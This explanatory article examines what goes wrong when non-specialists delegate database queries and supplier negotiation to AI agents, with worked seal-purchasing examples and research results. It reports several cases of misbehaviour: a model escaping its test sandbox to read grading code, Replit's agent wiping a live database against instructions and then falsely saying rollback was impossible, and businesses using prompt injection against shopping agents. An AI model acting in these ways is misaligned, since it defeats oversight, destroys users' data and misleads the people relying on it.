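# Delegating database analysis and negotiation to AI agents: what can go wrong when the person in charge is not a specialist

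## The work handed over, and what a non-specialist can check

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching a database or sending an offer to a supplier, without a person directing each step. Companies have begun to give agents two jobs that analysts and buyers used to do. The first is searching records, for example to find suppliers and their prices, parts that fail too often, or earlier court decisions relevant to a dispute. The second is negotiating with another party, or with that party's own agent, within limits a person has set. The search often comes first, because its results determine what the agent negotiates for. In March, Pactum (2026), which sells negotiating software to large firms, announced a product that combines the two jobs. One agent checks purchase requests against contracts and approved price lists, looks for an opportunity to negotiate, and then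 activates other agents to do the negotiating.

The principal is the person or company an agent acts for. A principal who could have done the work can judge the result by reading it, but a non-specialist can't. Someone who has never written a query (a formal request to a database) and has no training in statistics, purchasing or law sees much the same tidy answer whether the agent got it right or wrong.

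### The terms, and a buyer of seals

In an invented example, the owner of a pump-repair firm buys 1,200 seals a year at $10.00 each, $12,000 in all. She asks an agent to check her purchase records and suppliers' price lists to see whether she could pay less, and then to get the better price.

The supplier is the owner's counterpart, and so is any agent that bargains for it. Before the talks start, the owner chooses her set points, which are the quantity, a target price, a delivery date and the highest price she would accept. That highest price is her limit, which negotiation theory calls the reservation price. It should depend on her outside option, meaning what she gets if there is no deal. She can keep buying at $10.00, so a new supplier of the same seal on the same terms has to charge less than that to be worth the trouble of switching.

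The supplier has a limit too, a price below which it would rather not sell. The gap between the two limits is the surplus:

surplus per seal = buyer's limit − seller's limit

Any price between the limits leaves both sides better off, and the exact price determines how they split the gap. Each ten cents is worth $120 a year to the owner. She will probably not notice if her agent gives some of that money away, because any price under $10.00 is less than she pays now and she has no document showing how low the supplier would have gone.

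### How an early error gets past later checks

The agent searches the records, the findings become set points, the agent bargains towards those set points, and somebody accepts the result. Each step relies on the result of the one before it, without checking that result.

Suppose the agent's query counts every order twice and returns 2,400 seals a year instead of 1,200. No warning appears, so this is a silent error. The agent then finds a price break, a lower unit price for larger orders, that an order of 2,400 qualifies for and an order of 1,200 does not. It negotiates competently for 2,400 seals, and the owner receives a contract with a real supplier at a price within her limit, but for two years' worth of seals. She knows her own stock, so she might catch the error if she sees the quantity, but the summary may give only the new price and the yearly saving.

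Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how wrong numbers become harder to detect as they pass from one agent to the next. They chained four agents: a researcher that pulled figures from company filings, an analyst that computed changes and ratios, a writer that turned these into prose, and a reviewer that saw the text but not the filings. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40%. A language model acting as a sceptical auditor, with no access to the true figures, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. By then the analyst had turned a false cost figure into a growth rate, and the writer had turned the growth rate into a confident sentence about cost pressure. Wrong dollar amounts went undetected more often than wrong percentages, because a cost that is 13% off still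 looks reasonable, as would a seal price.

The position of a check mattered a great deal. An automatic comparison with the source figures left 58.4% of the errors in the report when it ran only at the end of the chain, against 60.7% with no check. When it ran after every agent, 16.2% remained. The gap is partly due to the design, since the check at the end could flag an error but no later agent remained to correct it. The results for the individual checks are more informative. The check on the researcher's raw figures caught 75.4% of the errors by itself, and all three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three escape rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) to predict that 10.6% of errors survive, which is lower than the 16.2% they measured. They attribute the difference to reformatted numbers, but multiplying also assumes that each check catches different errors, and here the later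 checks mostly caught what the first had already found. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, so the percentages will have changed, but a plausible wrong number is probably still hard to spot without its source.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined naturally occurring errors in the full logs of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents working on general research questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents fail, or how often they notice an early error and recover. An AI model also annotated the logs, reading each run only once. Still, both studies suggest that the doubled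 seal count is easiest to catch when the query result becomes a set point, before anyone starts to bargain.

### Three kinds of check

Anyone can check some of what an agent does, such as whether it followed a rule. The owner can compare the contract price with her limit and the delivery date with her deadline, or a short, ordinary program can do this for her.

Checking whether a fact is true takes more effort, but a layperson can often do it. She can phone the supplier, open its price list, or search for the court decision that the agent cites. Some facts, though, are in a database that she can query only through the agent whose work she wants to check.

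It usually takes a specialist to judge whether the work was any good, including whether the search reached the right suppliers, whether the rise in failures is real or an accident of a few bad months, and whether a better negotiator would have got another fifty cents. Most of the money depends on these questions. For example, a price one cent under the limit meets the rule but may still be a poor price.

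Economists have long studied services with this problem, which they call credence goods. The seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and the buyer may be unable to judge the quality even afterwards. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives financial, medical and legal services as examples, and reports that people in laboratory versions of these markets struggle with the strategy but still reach moderate cooperation through goodwill. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) points out that a consumer may use a language model to assess a self-interested expert, or may rely on the model itself for the expertise. In the second case, the model becomes an expert that the consumer "cannot adequately evaluate". Asking a second AI system to grade the bargain the first one negotiated may help, but the owner is no better able to judge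 the grade than the bargain.

### Walmart and Pactum

Large companies already delegate bargaining to AI at scale, and the American retailer Walmart is the most written-about example. Large buyers negotiate only with their major suppliers, who are typically a fifth of all suppliers and account for four fifths of spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. They offer the rest standard terms to take or leave. Walmart had Pactum's chatbot negotiate with some of these smaller suppliers.

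Walmart's business heads and buyers choose which suppliers to approach and which trades they would accept, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. The chatbot then presents alternatives to a person at the supplier, without the buyer's involvement. Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, showed Retail Dive a sample in which he played a small cheese vendor negotiating with a grocer. The software asked for a discount of 8.7%. He offered 3%, which was too little, and then agreed to wait 60 days for payment instead of 30. The software lowered its request to 4.8%, and he accepted. The software can make that trade only if it has a figure for what the 30-day delay is worth to the grocer, and that figure comes from the set-up.

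The first trial covered Canadian suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The first-hand account, *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Harvard Business Review, November 2022), is partly Walmart's own, since it was co-written by Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing. According to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, a summary by the trade association ASCM, 64% of participating suppliers reached agreement against a goal of 20%, in 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

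Other figures in circulation come from the vendor, Pactum. Rand gave the gain per deal to the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who reported it in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (2021). Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* traces the often-repeated 3% saving to Pactum, and the company still publishes its own supplier survey result in *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*.

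| Figure | Reported by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 64% agreement, 1.5% savings (Canada) | ASCM | Walmart's pilot, second-hand |
| 68% agreement, 3% savings (after expansion) | ASCM, citing Forbes | Pactum, at least for the 3% |
| 7–10% average savings | MIT Sloan Management Review | Researchers studying the companies |
| 2.8–6.8% gain in profitability per deal | Kahn | Pactum's chief executive |
| 82% of suppliers preferred the software to a human | Pactum | Pactum |

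The reported savings from one retailer's use of one product vary widely, from 1.5% to 10%. Differences in country, goods and year may explain some of the variation, as may different definitions of a saving, since none of these accounts gives the baseline. The agreement rates also leave out suppliers who never took part. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* reports that 63% of contacted suppliers start a negotiation across the company's customers.

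The benefit is still real. A buyer's time costs too much to spend on a small contract, while the chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Most of the smaller suppliers welcomed the chance to negotiate with Walmart for the first time, and 83% of those surveyed liked being able to make a counteroffer. In 2023, Genuine Cable Group, an American firm with 1,200 employees, was preparing a chatbot for its suppliers, where some deals came to only $10,000 a year, slightly less than the pump repairer spends on seals. Without an agent, purchases of this size usually wouldn't be negotiated at all.

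The small firm lacks the expert help that Walmart could draw on. Kahn writes that when a client adopted the software, negotiation experts from Pactum helped it define its desired terms, its trade-offs and the limits it would not cross. Rand told Retail Dive that this usually took three analysts and a week or more of interviews, and that the system suited large and medium grocers "but not the small ones". Kahn reports that a trial cost $25,000 and a licence $120,000 a year; the licence alone is ten times the seal bill. Set-up has since become easier. Pactum now advertises guided configuration and a pilot that is live within two to four weeks, and it recommends starting with industrial supplies, which include seals. But it still expects a pilot of around 150 negotiations and a procurement team to set the limits, while the owner has only a handful of suppliers and no team to help her.

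The technology may also differ. MIT Sloan Management Review describes these procurement tools as deterministic, because the company programs the acceptable trades in advance and so rules out surprise results. An agent built on a general-purpose language model writes its own messages and offers, and can reach different bargains from the same instructions. Walmart's record is therefore weak evidence for what happens when a small firm gives such an agent its purchase ledger and a target price.

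### From assisted to fully autonomous

Firms differ in how much of the chain they hand over. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, describe three stages:

- **Assisted.** The software flags a contract that is due for renewal and drafts the new terms, but sends nothing to the supplier.
- **Semi-autonomous.** The software accepts clauses that the company has approved beforehand, or moves a price within set limits, while people keep the critical decisions. At the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement.
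- **Fully autonomous.** The software negotiates from start to finish. Walmart uses it this way, without human approval, to settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items.

At every stage, they add, the company answers for the software's mistakes.

Consumers are starting to get a simple version of the same choice. Walmart announced in October 2026 that shoppers would be able to authorise an AI agent and either give it a spending limit or approve each transaction, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. In Project Deal, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents bargained over belongings for the company's employees. Any shopper can understand a spending limit, which caps the loss but does not affect how well the agent chooses.

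Approving each deal is the more careful option when the approver is a specialist. Maersk's expert knows what freight costs and can reject a bad rate immediately. The owner of the pump-repair firm, asked to approve her seal contract, can check that the price is under her limit and that the supplier exists. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. It places the approver at the fourth level, close to full autonomy, and lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question.

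## Giving an agent access to a database and checking its answers

A database keeps records in tables, like the sheets of a spreadsheet. Each row describes one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one fact about it, such as its date. The pump-repair firm might have tables of orders, deliveries and suppliers, linked by order numbers and supplier numbers.

Suppose the owner asks her agent how many seals the firm bought last year and what they cost. The agent reads the schema, which lists the tables and columns and sometimes describes them. It picks the tables it needs, writes a query in SQL, sends it to the database and turns the result into a sentence. For this question the query could be:

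```
SELECT SUM(quantity), SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE item = 'seal'
  AND order_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-01-01'
```

This query selects the rows for seals ordered in 2025 from the orders table and adds up their quantities and amounts. An owner who can't read SQL can rely only on the agent's sentence. The database runs any query that follows SQL's rules, even if it doesn't match the question.

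Large companies already work this way. Uber's system handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, according to Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*

### Where a query goes wrong

"Last year" can mean the calendar year, the firm's financial year or the past twelve months, and "bought" can mean ordered, delivered or paid for. An agent may pick one meaning without asking the owner which she meant. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) gave a language model questions about a cancer database. Ten of the questions contained a word, such as "score", that could refer to several columns. Even with the best prompt, the model recognised only three of these as ambiguous. For the others, it often chose one matching column and wrote a query for it.

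The agent can also pick the wrong table. A firm that changed its accounting software in 2024 may still have the earlier orders table, which stopped growing that year, or a supplier price list that nobody has updated since. A query on either one runs normally and returns stale figures. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026), in *Argo-Bench*, built an artificial company database for testing agents and deliberately left out such remnants so that every question would have one right answer. The consultants who helped design it called this omission the most significant difference between the database and their customers' systems. The owner can check for stale data by asking for the date of the newest record in each table the agent used.

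Linking tables can also cause errors, because different databases often write the same identifier differently. Ma and colleagues found this when they interviewed six companies that were building data agents. In the test they built from these interviews, a book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. If the agent doesn't reconcile the two, the rows don't match and can drop out of the total. The agents they tested usually found the right data, and 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code.

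The filters, the conditions that decide which rows count, can also be wrong. *SQLucid* (2024), which presents a tool for explaining queries in plain English, gives the example of a request about flights in the first quarter of 2022 that turns into a query for January of any year. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) point out that a search for countries whose form of government is "Republic" misses every "Federal Republic". The seal query above may have a similar fault. If the orders table keeps cancelled orders and marks them as cancelled, the query counts them, because it has no filter to exclude them.

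### An order counted three times

The owner's 1,200 seals, again in invented figures, came from three orders: 500 seals for $5,000, 400 for $4,000 and 300 for $3,000. The supplier delivered the first order in three parts and each of the others in one. She asks the agent what she spent on seals that arrived last year. The amounts are in the orders table and the arrival dates are in the deliveries table, so the agent joins the two, which pairs each order with each of its deliveries.

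| Order | Delivery | Seals ordered | Order amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | February | 500 | $5,000 |
| A | March | 500 | $5,000 |
| A | April | 500 | $5,000 |
| B | June | 400 | $4,000 |
| C | October | 300 | $3,000 |
| **Sum** | | **2,200** | **$22,000** |

Each row in this table is correct, but the total is wrong because Order A appears once for each of its three deliveries, with its full amount each time. The $5,000 order is therefore counted as $15,000. Database specialists call this a join fanout, and *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) treats it as a standard pitfall of adding up joined tables.

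The most natural check, comparing the price per seal with the $10.00 the owner knows she pays, doesn't catch the error. The join has inflated the spending and the quantity by the same factor, so $22,000 divided by 2,200 is still exactly $10.00.

She can catch the error by comparing the total with her accounts, which show that she paid the seal supplier $12,000 for the year. The agent's figure is $10,000 higher. She can send the answer back without reading any SQL or knowing what went wrong. But the comparison figure has to come from a source the query didn't use, such as the year-end accounts or the bank statements. If she asks the agent to look up the total, it may run the same faulty join. Small differences are normal, because she may pay in January for seals that arrived in December and the accounts may include tax or freight, but a gap of 83% needs an explanation.

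A total can match even when some of the details behind it are wrong. If the agent has mixed up two sizes of seal, the sum stays the same. The owner can ask for the list of orders behind the total and look up a few that she remembers. In this case the list would also show order A three times.

The better agents sometimes make comparisons like this on their own. One task in Argo-Bench asked whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members of a food-delivery service. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays on record for weeks longer. Twenty-four of the failed runs relied on the contract dates, and seven of those had every other figure right to within a few dollars. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also started from the contract dates, but then compared its list of members with the orders on which the company had actually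 applied a member benefit. It found 1,057 orders that didn't fit and started again. It was one of only three models to publish the right table. Before the agent starts negotiating for the 2,200, the owner can ask it in plain words to compare its totals with a second record and report both figures.

### Questions the data cannot answer

Zhong and colleagues describe a table of orchestras that gives each orchestra's founding year and recording company. One question in a widely used test set is which recording company is the oldest. It can't be answered from the table, which doesn't give the companies' founding years. The database experts who wrote the official solution still supplied a query, which returns the recording company of the oldest orchestra. One of the study's participants noticed the problem.

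The owner could easily ask a question that her database can't answer. For example, she might ask which supplier is most often late when the deliveries table holds arrival dates but no promised dates. An agent might instead rank the suppliers by the time between order and arrival, which penalises a supplier that delivered in six weeks, as promised.

Questions like these are common. Saxer and colleagues cite an earlier study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were unanswerable, ambiguous or otherwise problematic. They had GPT-4o draft such questions for their cancer database and selected 80 to test whether another model would decline to answer. Given written rules about when to decline, the model declined a little over a third. Adding worked examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to almost 80%. The model then recognized almost every question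 about a nonexistent column, but only half of those about missing values. The schema shows which columns exist, but it can list a column for cancer type without listing the types in it.

When values are missing from a database, a query often returns zero or an empty list. If the owner asks how many ceramic seals she bought, and the item column lists them only as "seal", the query correctly returns zero. That could mean she bought none or that nobody recorded the material. She would probably question a zero for something she buys every month, but she might accept it for a part she has never thought about.

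Saxer and colleagues also found that a common safeguard can make matters worse for a layperson. When the database rejected a query, their system sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction. This eliminated the rejections but increased the number of incorrect results. The owner can tell that something is wrong when a query fails, but some of the repaired queries returned incorrect results without an error message. Their model, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024, so the detection rates are probably higher today.

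Newer models notice more problems, but they don't always change their answers as a result. In another Argo-Bench task, agents had to count the location reports that couriers' phones had sent. Idle phones reported every half hour, but the database kept only one report an hour. Of the 47 completed runs, 46 got every monthly count wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway. Such a warning is useful only if it reaches the person relying on the number, so the owner should ask the agent to include any doubts in the same message as the result, and read them before passing the figure on.

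### How accurate the agents are

Researchers measure this skill with text-to-SQL benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its problems can require over 100 lines of SQL. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that the best score on one version, Spider 2.0-Snow, rose from 23.8% at release to 96.7% in September 2026. On BIRD, an older benchmark, the best system scores 82.4%, compared with 93.0% for a group of data engineers and database students.

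These scores are less reliable than they look. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit the benchmarks' own answers with the help of an AI reviewer. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question sample of BIRD and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow problems whose solutions were public. Some questions were ambiguous, and some solutions were wrong. For example, one solution swapped latitude and longitude, and another included kindergarten pupils in its answer to a question about grades 1 to 12. When the team corrected 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems, one system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

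So a high score can partly reflect agreement with mistakes in the benchmark's own solutions. The Spider team updated its solutions in October 2025, after the version that Jin and colleagues audited, and the present error rate may be lower. The team has also published all the expected answers so that developers can test their own systems, which makes it easier to tune a system to the benchmark. People who knew SQL wrote the audited solutions and other people reviewed them, yet about half contained errors. It would therefore help a non-specialist to hire someone to check the agent's query, but the reviewer could still miss errors.

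More recent benchmarks try to come closer to office work, and the scores fall steeply.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Write queries for large, mostly public databases | 96.7% | Tomitsuka and colleagues |
| BIRD | Write queries for smaller databases | 82.4% | Tomitsuka and colleagues |
| Data Agent Benchmark | Combine inconsistent records from several databases | 57% | Ma and colleagues |
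| Argo-Bench | Analyse one company's records and act on the findings | 34.8% | Tomitsuka and colleagues |

The 57% is, if anything, too high, because the grading accepts a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong ones. But it comes from models that newer ones have since replaced. The 34.8% is the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models available in September 2026, and counts only tasks on which it scored at least 95 out of 100. Its average score was 59.5.

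The owner cannot use either figure to estimate how often her own agent will be wrong. The Argo-Bench database has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, while hers has a handful of tables, and many of the benchmark's tasks require forecasts or decisions that go well beyond counting seals. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for a company called TextQL, say that the benchmark compares agents and does not estimate their performance on a real company's data. Her questions are easier than the benchmark's, but her records are probably untidier. Even in a small firm, a neat table with the right headings is very weak evidence that the numbers in it are right. Among the tables that agents prepared for dashboards in the benchmark, 66.9% of those with the correct structure scored zero for their contents.

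Agents do better when they know the purpose of the question. In one group of Argo-Bench tasks, agents had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the bonuses the delivery company paid its couriers. GPT-6 Astra made a careful statistical analysis and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. But the company paid these bonuses to avoid a more expensive kind of pay at busy times, and the plan lost $86,281. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose by itself and saved $3.09 million. When the instructions explained what the bonuses were for, and mentioned that the company had withheld them at random in some places, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7.

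It also matters where the agent has to find that information. *EntSQL* (2026) tested questions that depend on a company's own rules and definitions. When the rules were somewhere in long documents, the best system answered 15.9% of the questions correctly. Models used the same knowledge better when they received only the relevant part. The owner can supply that part without training. She knows that her financial year starts in April, that cancelled orders stay in the table, and that she wants the quantity in order to negotiate a price. Stating these three facts at the top of her request may help more than giving the agent access to every file the firm has.

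### Whether people catch a wrong answer

Even people who know SQL miss many errors. In a study by Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, 20 analysts and graduate students with SQL skills each worked on 12 questions. Half used an AI tool built on GPT-4o, which showed its query and let them edit it, and the other half wrote their own queries. The AI group took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, against 64% for the other group. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and part of it comes from one participant whose tool kept timing out.

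In both groups, more than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error message and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors in a database were named Adam. Four of the ten people with the AI tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors called Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Nobody could tell from the number alone that it was wrong, but someone who knew no SQL could have found the mistake by asking for the 39 names, because Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams would have been among them.

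Ipeirotis and Zheng tested only people who knew SQL, but some earlier experiments included people who didn't. The SQLucid study had 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL. They worked with three tools that each got the first query right only about half the time, and they could inspect and correct each query before moving on. One tool asked multiple-choice questions about what the user meant, and 44% of the tasks finished with it were still wrong. Another let users change single terms from a menu, and 33% were wrong. The third, SQLucid, described the query step by step in plain English, let users edit the steps, and showed the data after each one. With it, 15% were wrong. Students who had never used SQL got 5.4 of 8 tasks right with SQLucid, almost as many as the 5.9 that students fluent in SQL got right.

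That is the best evidence that a non-specialist can check a query, but SQLucid's explanations came from a fixed program that translated each part of the query in turn, so they always matched it. An agent that describes its own query in free text may describe what the query was meant to do rather than what it does. The students also had small, clean databases and a tool that failed half the time, which gave them good reason to look closely. Some errors also sound correct when described in English. SQLucid would describe the faulty join in the seal example as merging the orders table with the deliveries table, which is what the owner would expect. She would have to look at the rows after that step to see that order A appears three times.

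*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes a less encouraging experiment, in which 26 people, nine of them SQL novices, could choose from aids including step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a chatbot. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that none of these made people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the SQL directly, although the non-experts found the explanations more useful. The errors were harder than in earlier studies, and the aids did little to help people tell whether their repairs had worked.

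Zhong and colleagues tested a way to check queries without reading them. An AI model wrote several candidate queries for each question, and software then searched for a small invented table on which the candidates gave different results. Eleven students who didn't know SQL saw only the question, the table (eight rows on average) and the possible results, and chose the result they thought was right. Their combined choices identified the correct query for 75% of the questions, as often as the experts who had written the test set. The model's first choice was correct for 59%.

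The owner can try a simple version of this. She invents three orders, splits one of them into several deliveries, adds up the orders by hand, and has the agent run its query unchanged on the invented records. The test will expose a double count only if she thinks to include a split order. In the experiment, the software came up with such cases.

People seldom check unprompted, however. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed novices making charts with ChatGPT. The charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, but the participants were satisfied and trusted the tool, and the study recorded only three attempts to verify the data. Most people reacted only when something seemed wrong, and a silent error gives no such sign. Making the comparison with the accounts a fixed step is therefore safer than relying on the owner to become suspicious, especially since people who approve many results tend to look less closely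 over time.

### Access rights, copies and backups

An agent that can write to the database can damage the records as well as give wrong answers. An owner who only wants her questions answered has no reason to risk giving it write access.

Every program that connects to a database uses an account, and the administrator decides what each account may do. With read-only rights, the agent can run queries like the one above, but the database rejects any command to change or delete a record. An agent can misread or ignore an instruction not to delete anything, whereas the database applies the permission to every command it receives. The owner will probably need her software supplier to set this up, but she can test it herself. She can add a made-up supplier to a spare copy of the database, give the agent's account the same rights there, and ask the agent to delete the entry. If the entry disappears,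 the account isn't read-only.

An agent with read-only access can still reveal private information. It can repeat anything it reads in the payroll, and if it later bargains with the seal supplier, it could reveal what the firm pays other suppliers. The agent's account should therefore give it access only to the tables needed for the task.

Giving the agent a copy of the data is safer still. Heavy queries then can't slow down the working system, and the firm can replace a damaged copy in minutes. But the copy won't include later changes to the data, so every answer based on it should give the copy's date.

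The barrier has to hold even when the agent looks for a way around it. Tomitsuka and colleagues report that, while they were developing Argo-Bench, one model escaped from a poorly isolated test environment and read the code that graded its work. For the same reason, the agent's account should have no access to where the firm keeps its backups. Before anyone relies on a backup, the supplier should restore it to a spare machine, and the owner should check that last year's seal purchases still come to $12,000.

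The best-known accident of this kind happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and describing the project day by day on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data.

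Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it failed because the agent's account still had permission to delete data. Replit responded by separating the development database from the one customers use and adding a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. The agent's false claim that a rollback was impossible could have done as much harm as the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up. An owner who has restored a backup before doesn't have to rely on the agent to know whether it can be done.

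## Finding suppliers and comparing price breaks

The owner of the pump-repair firm can see from her purchase records how many seals she uses and what she pays for them. To find out what other suppliers would charge, her agent has to search catalogues, marketplaces and price lists, and most of that information comes from people who want to sell to her.

According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Alibaba's Accio already supplies agents that find suppliers and negotiate prices with them. *Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket agent that weighs suppliers' delivery times, minimum orders and past prices, then drafts purchase orders for a person to approve.

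### From a search to a shortlist

The agent first turns the request into search terms. A search for "pump seal" returns thousands of products that won't fit. The manufacturer's part number is precise, but searching for it misses suppliers who sell the same seal under their own part numbers. The agent then filters the results by conditions such as delivery time and minimum order, asks the remaining suppliers for quotes, and ranks the replies.

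A bad filter is hard to notice because the suppliers it removes don't appear in the answer. If the agent excludes every supplier with a minimum order above 200 seals, the owner never learns that one of them offers a better price at 500. She can ask for a list of the rejected suppliers and the reason for each rejection. She needs no training to read it, and it may be worth phoning a supplier that was rejected for a reason such as "no delivery date given".

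The quotes also have to be checked and put on the same basis before anyone can compare them. One supplier may include freight while another doesn't, one may give the price of a box of ten instead of a single unit, and one may send a price that has expired. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that puts suppliers' bids into a common format, and claims that the agent automates more than 80% of the work of analysing them.

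*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests this step. The agent has to choose one of four suppliers, using their current quotes, not superseded ones, and calculating each cost as quantity times unit price plus shipping. The buyer will wait at most 6, 10 or 14 days for delivery, but the task doesn't state this limit. The files contain several misleading substitutes, including an old version of the limit, the limit for a different purchase and a supplier's suggestion. An agent that relies on one of these can get every cost right and still choose a supplier who delivers too late. The owner avoids this problem by stating her latest acceptable delivery date at the start.

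### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole sequence from search to payment. The team, mostly from Microsoft, built an artificial market in which every customer had an assistant agent and every business a service agent. An assistant could search a directory, exchange messages with businesses, receive priced proposals and pay for one. At the start, the assistant didn't know which businesses could meet the request or what they charged, and the businesses didn't know the customer's budget.

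The customers wanted one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant, or one to three jobs from a contractor, along with one or two extras such as outdoor seating or a background-checked crew. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 and 300. The researchers scored each purchase by what the customer gained:

customer's gain = value of the need × fit − price

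Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. A customer who pays $20 for an order with an average price of $20 gains $20 if the order is complete and loses $20 if it isn't.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the researchers gave the assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. The gains fell when the assistants had to write their own searches and page through the results. Much of the loss therefore came from the search, before the assistants had any offers to compare. The commercial models still did better than a shopper who takes the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras.

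Customers did worse when the models saw more search results. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to a hundred cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than its figure suggests. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but across the models, contacting more businesses was not associated with better choices.

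The most lopsided result was the assistants' preference for the first proposal they received, which they accepted in 60% to 100% of cases. They seldom accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, but the smallest advantage was 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%), when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

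Taking the first of several equally good offers costs the customer nothing, so these percentages don't measure lost money. But the researchers suspect that the habit of taking the first offer helps explain why long lists do harm. An assistant that writes to more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable proposal first and accept it.

A supplier whose software replies to the owner's agent within a second could win against one whose sales clerk sends a better price the next morning. The owner can set a closing date for quotes and have the agent save them all in one table. If she starts the ranking only after that date, in a new session, the order in which the quotes arrived should matter much less.

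The order of the search results affected the models' choices less than the order of the replies did. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third one listed in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

The researchers also had some businesses write dishonest descriptions of themselves, with invented awards or customer counts, alarming claims about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent (prompt injection). A counterpart can use similar pressure during bargaining, but these descriptions reach the agent earlier, while it is still deciding whom to deal with.

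None of these tactics had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the stronger injected instructions had some success with Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two of the small open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used injected instructions, and they also ordered from it more when it made ordinary false claims.

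### Listing order, claims and the choice of model

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the Microsoft study, and researchers have tested some of the newer ones on parts of the same problem. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features.

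A model's settings matter as well as its size. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a product's position affected the final choice mainly when the model ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that makes answers faster and cheaper. The owner may not know which setting her software uses, but she can ask the vendor.

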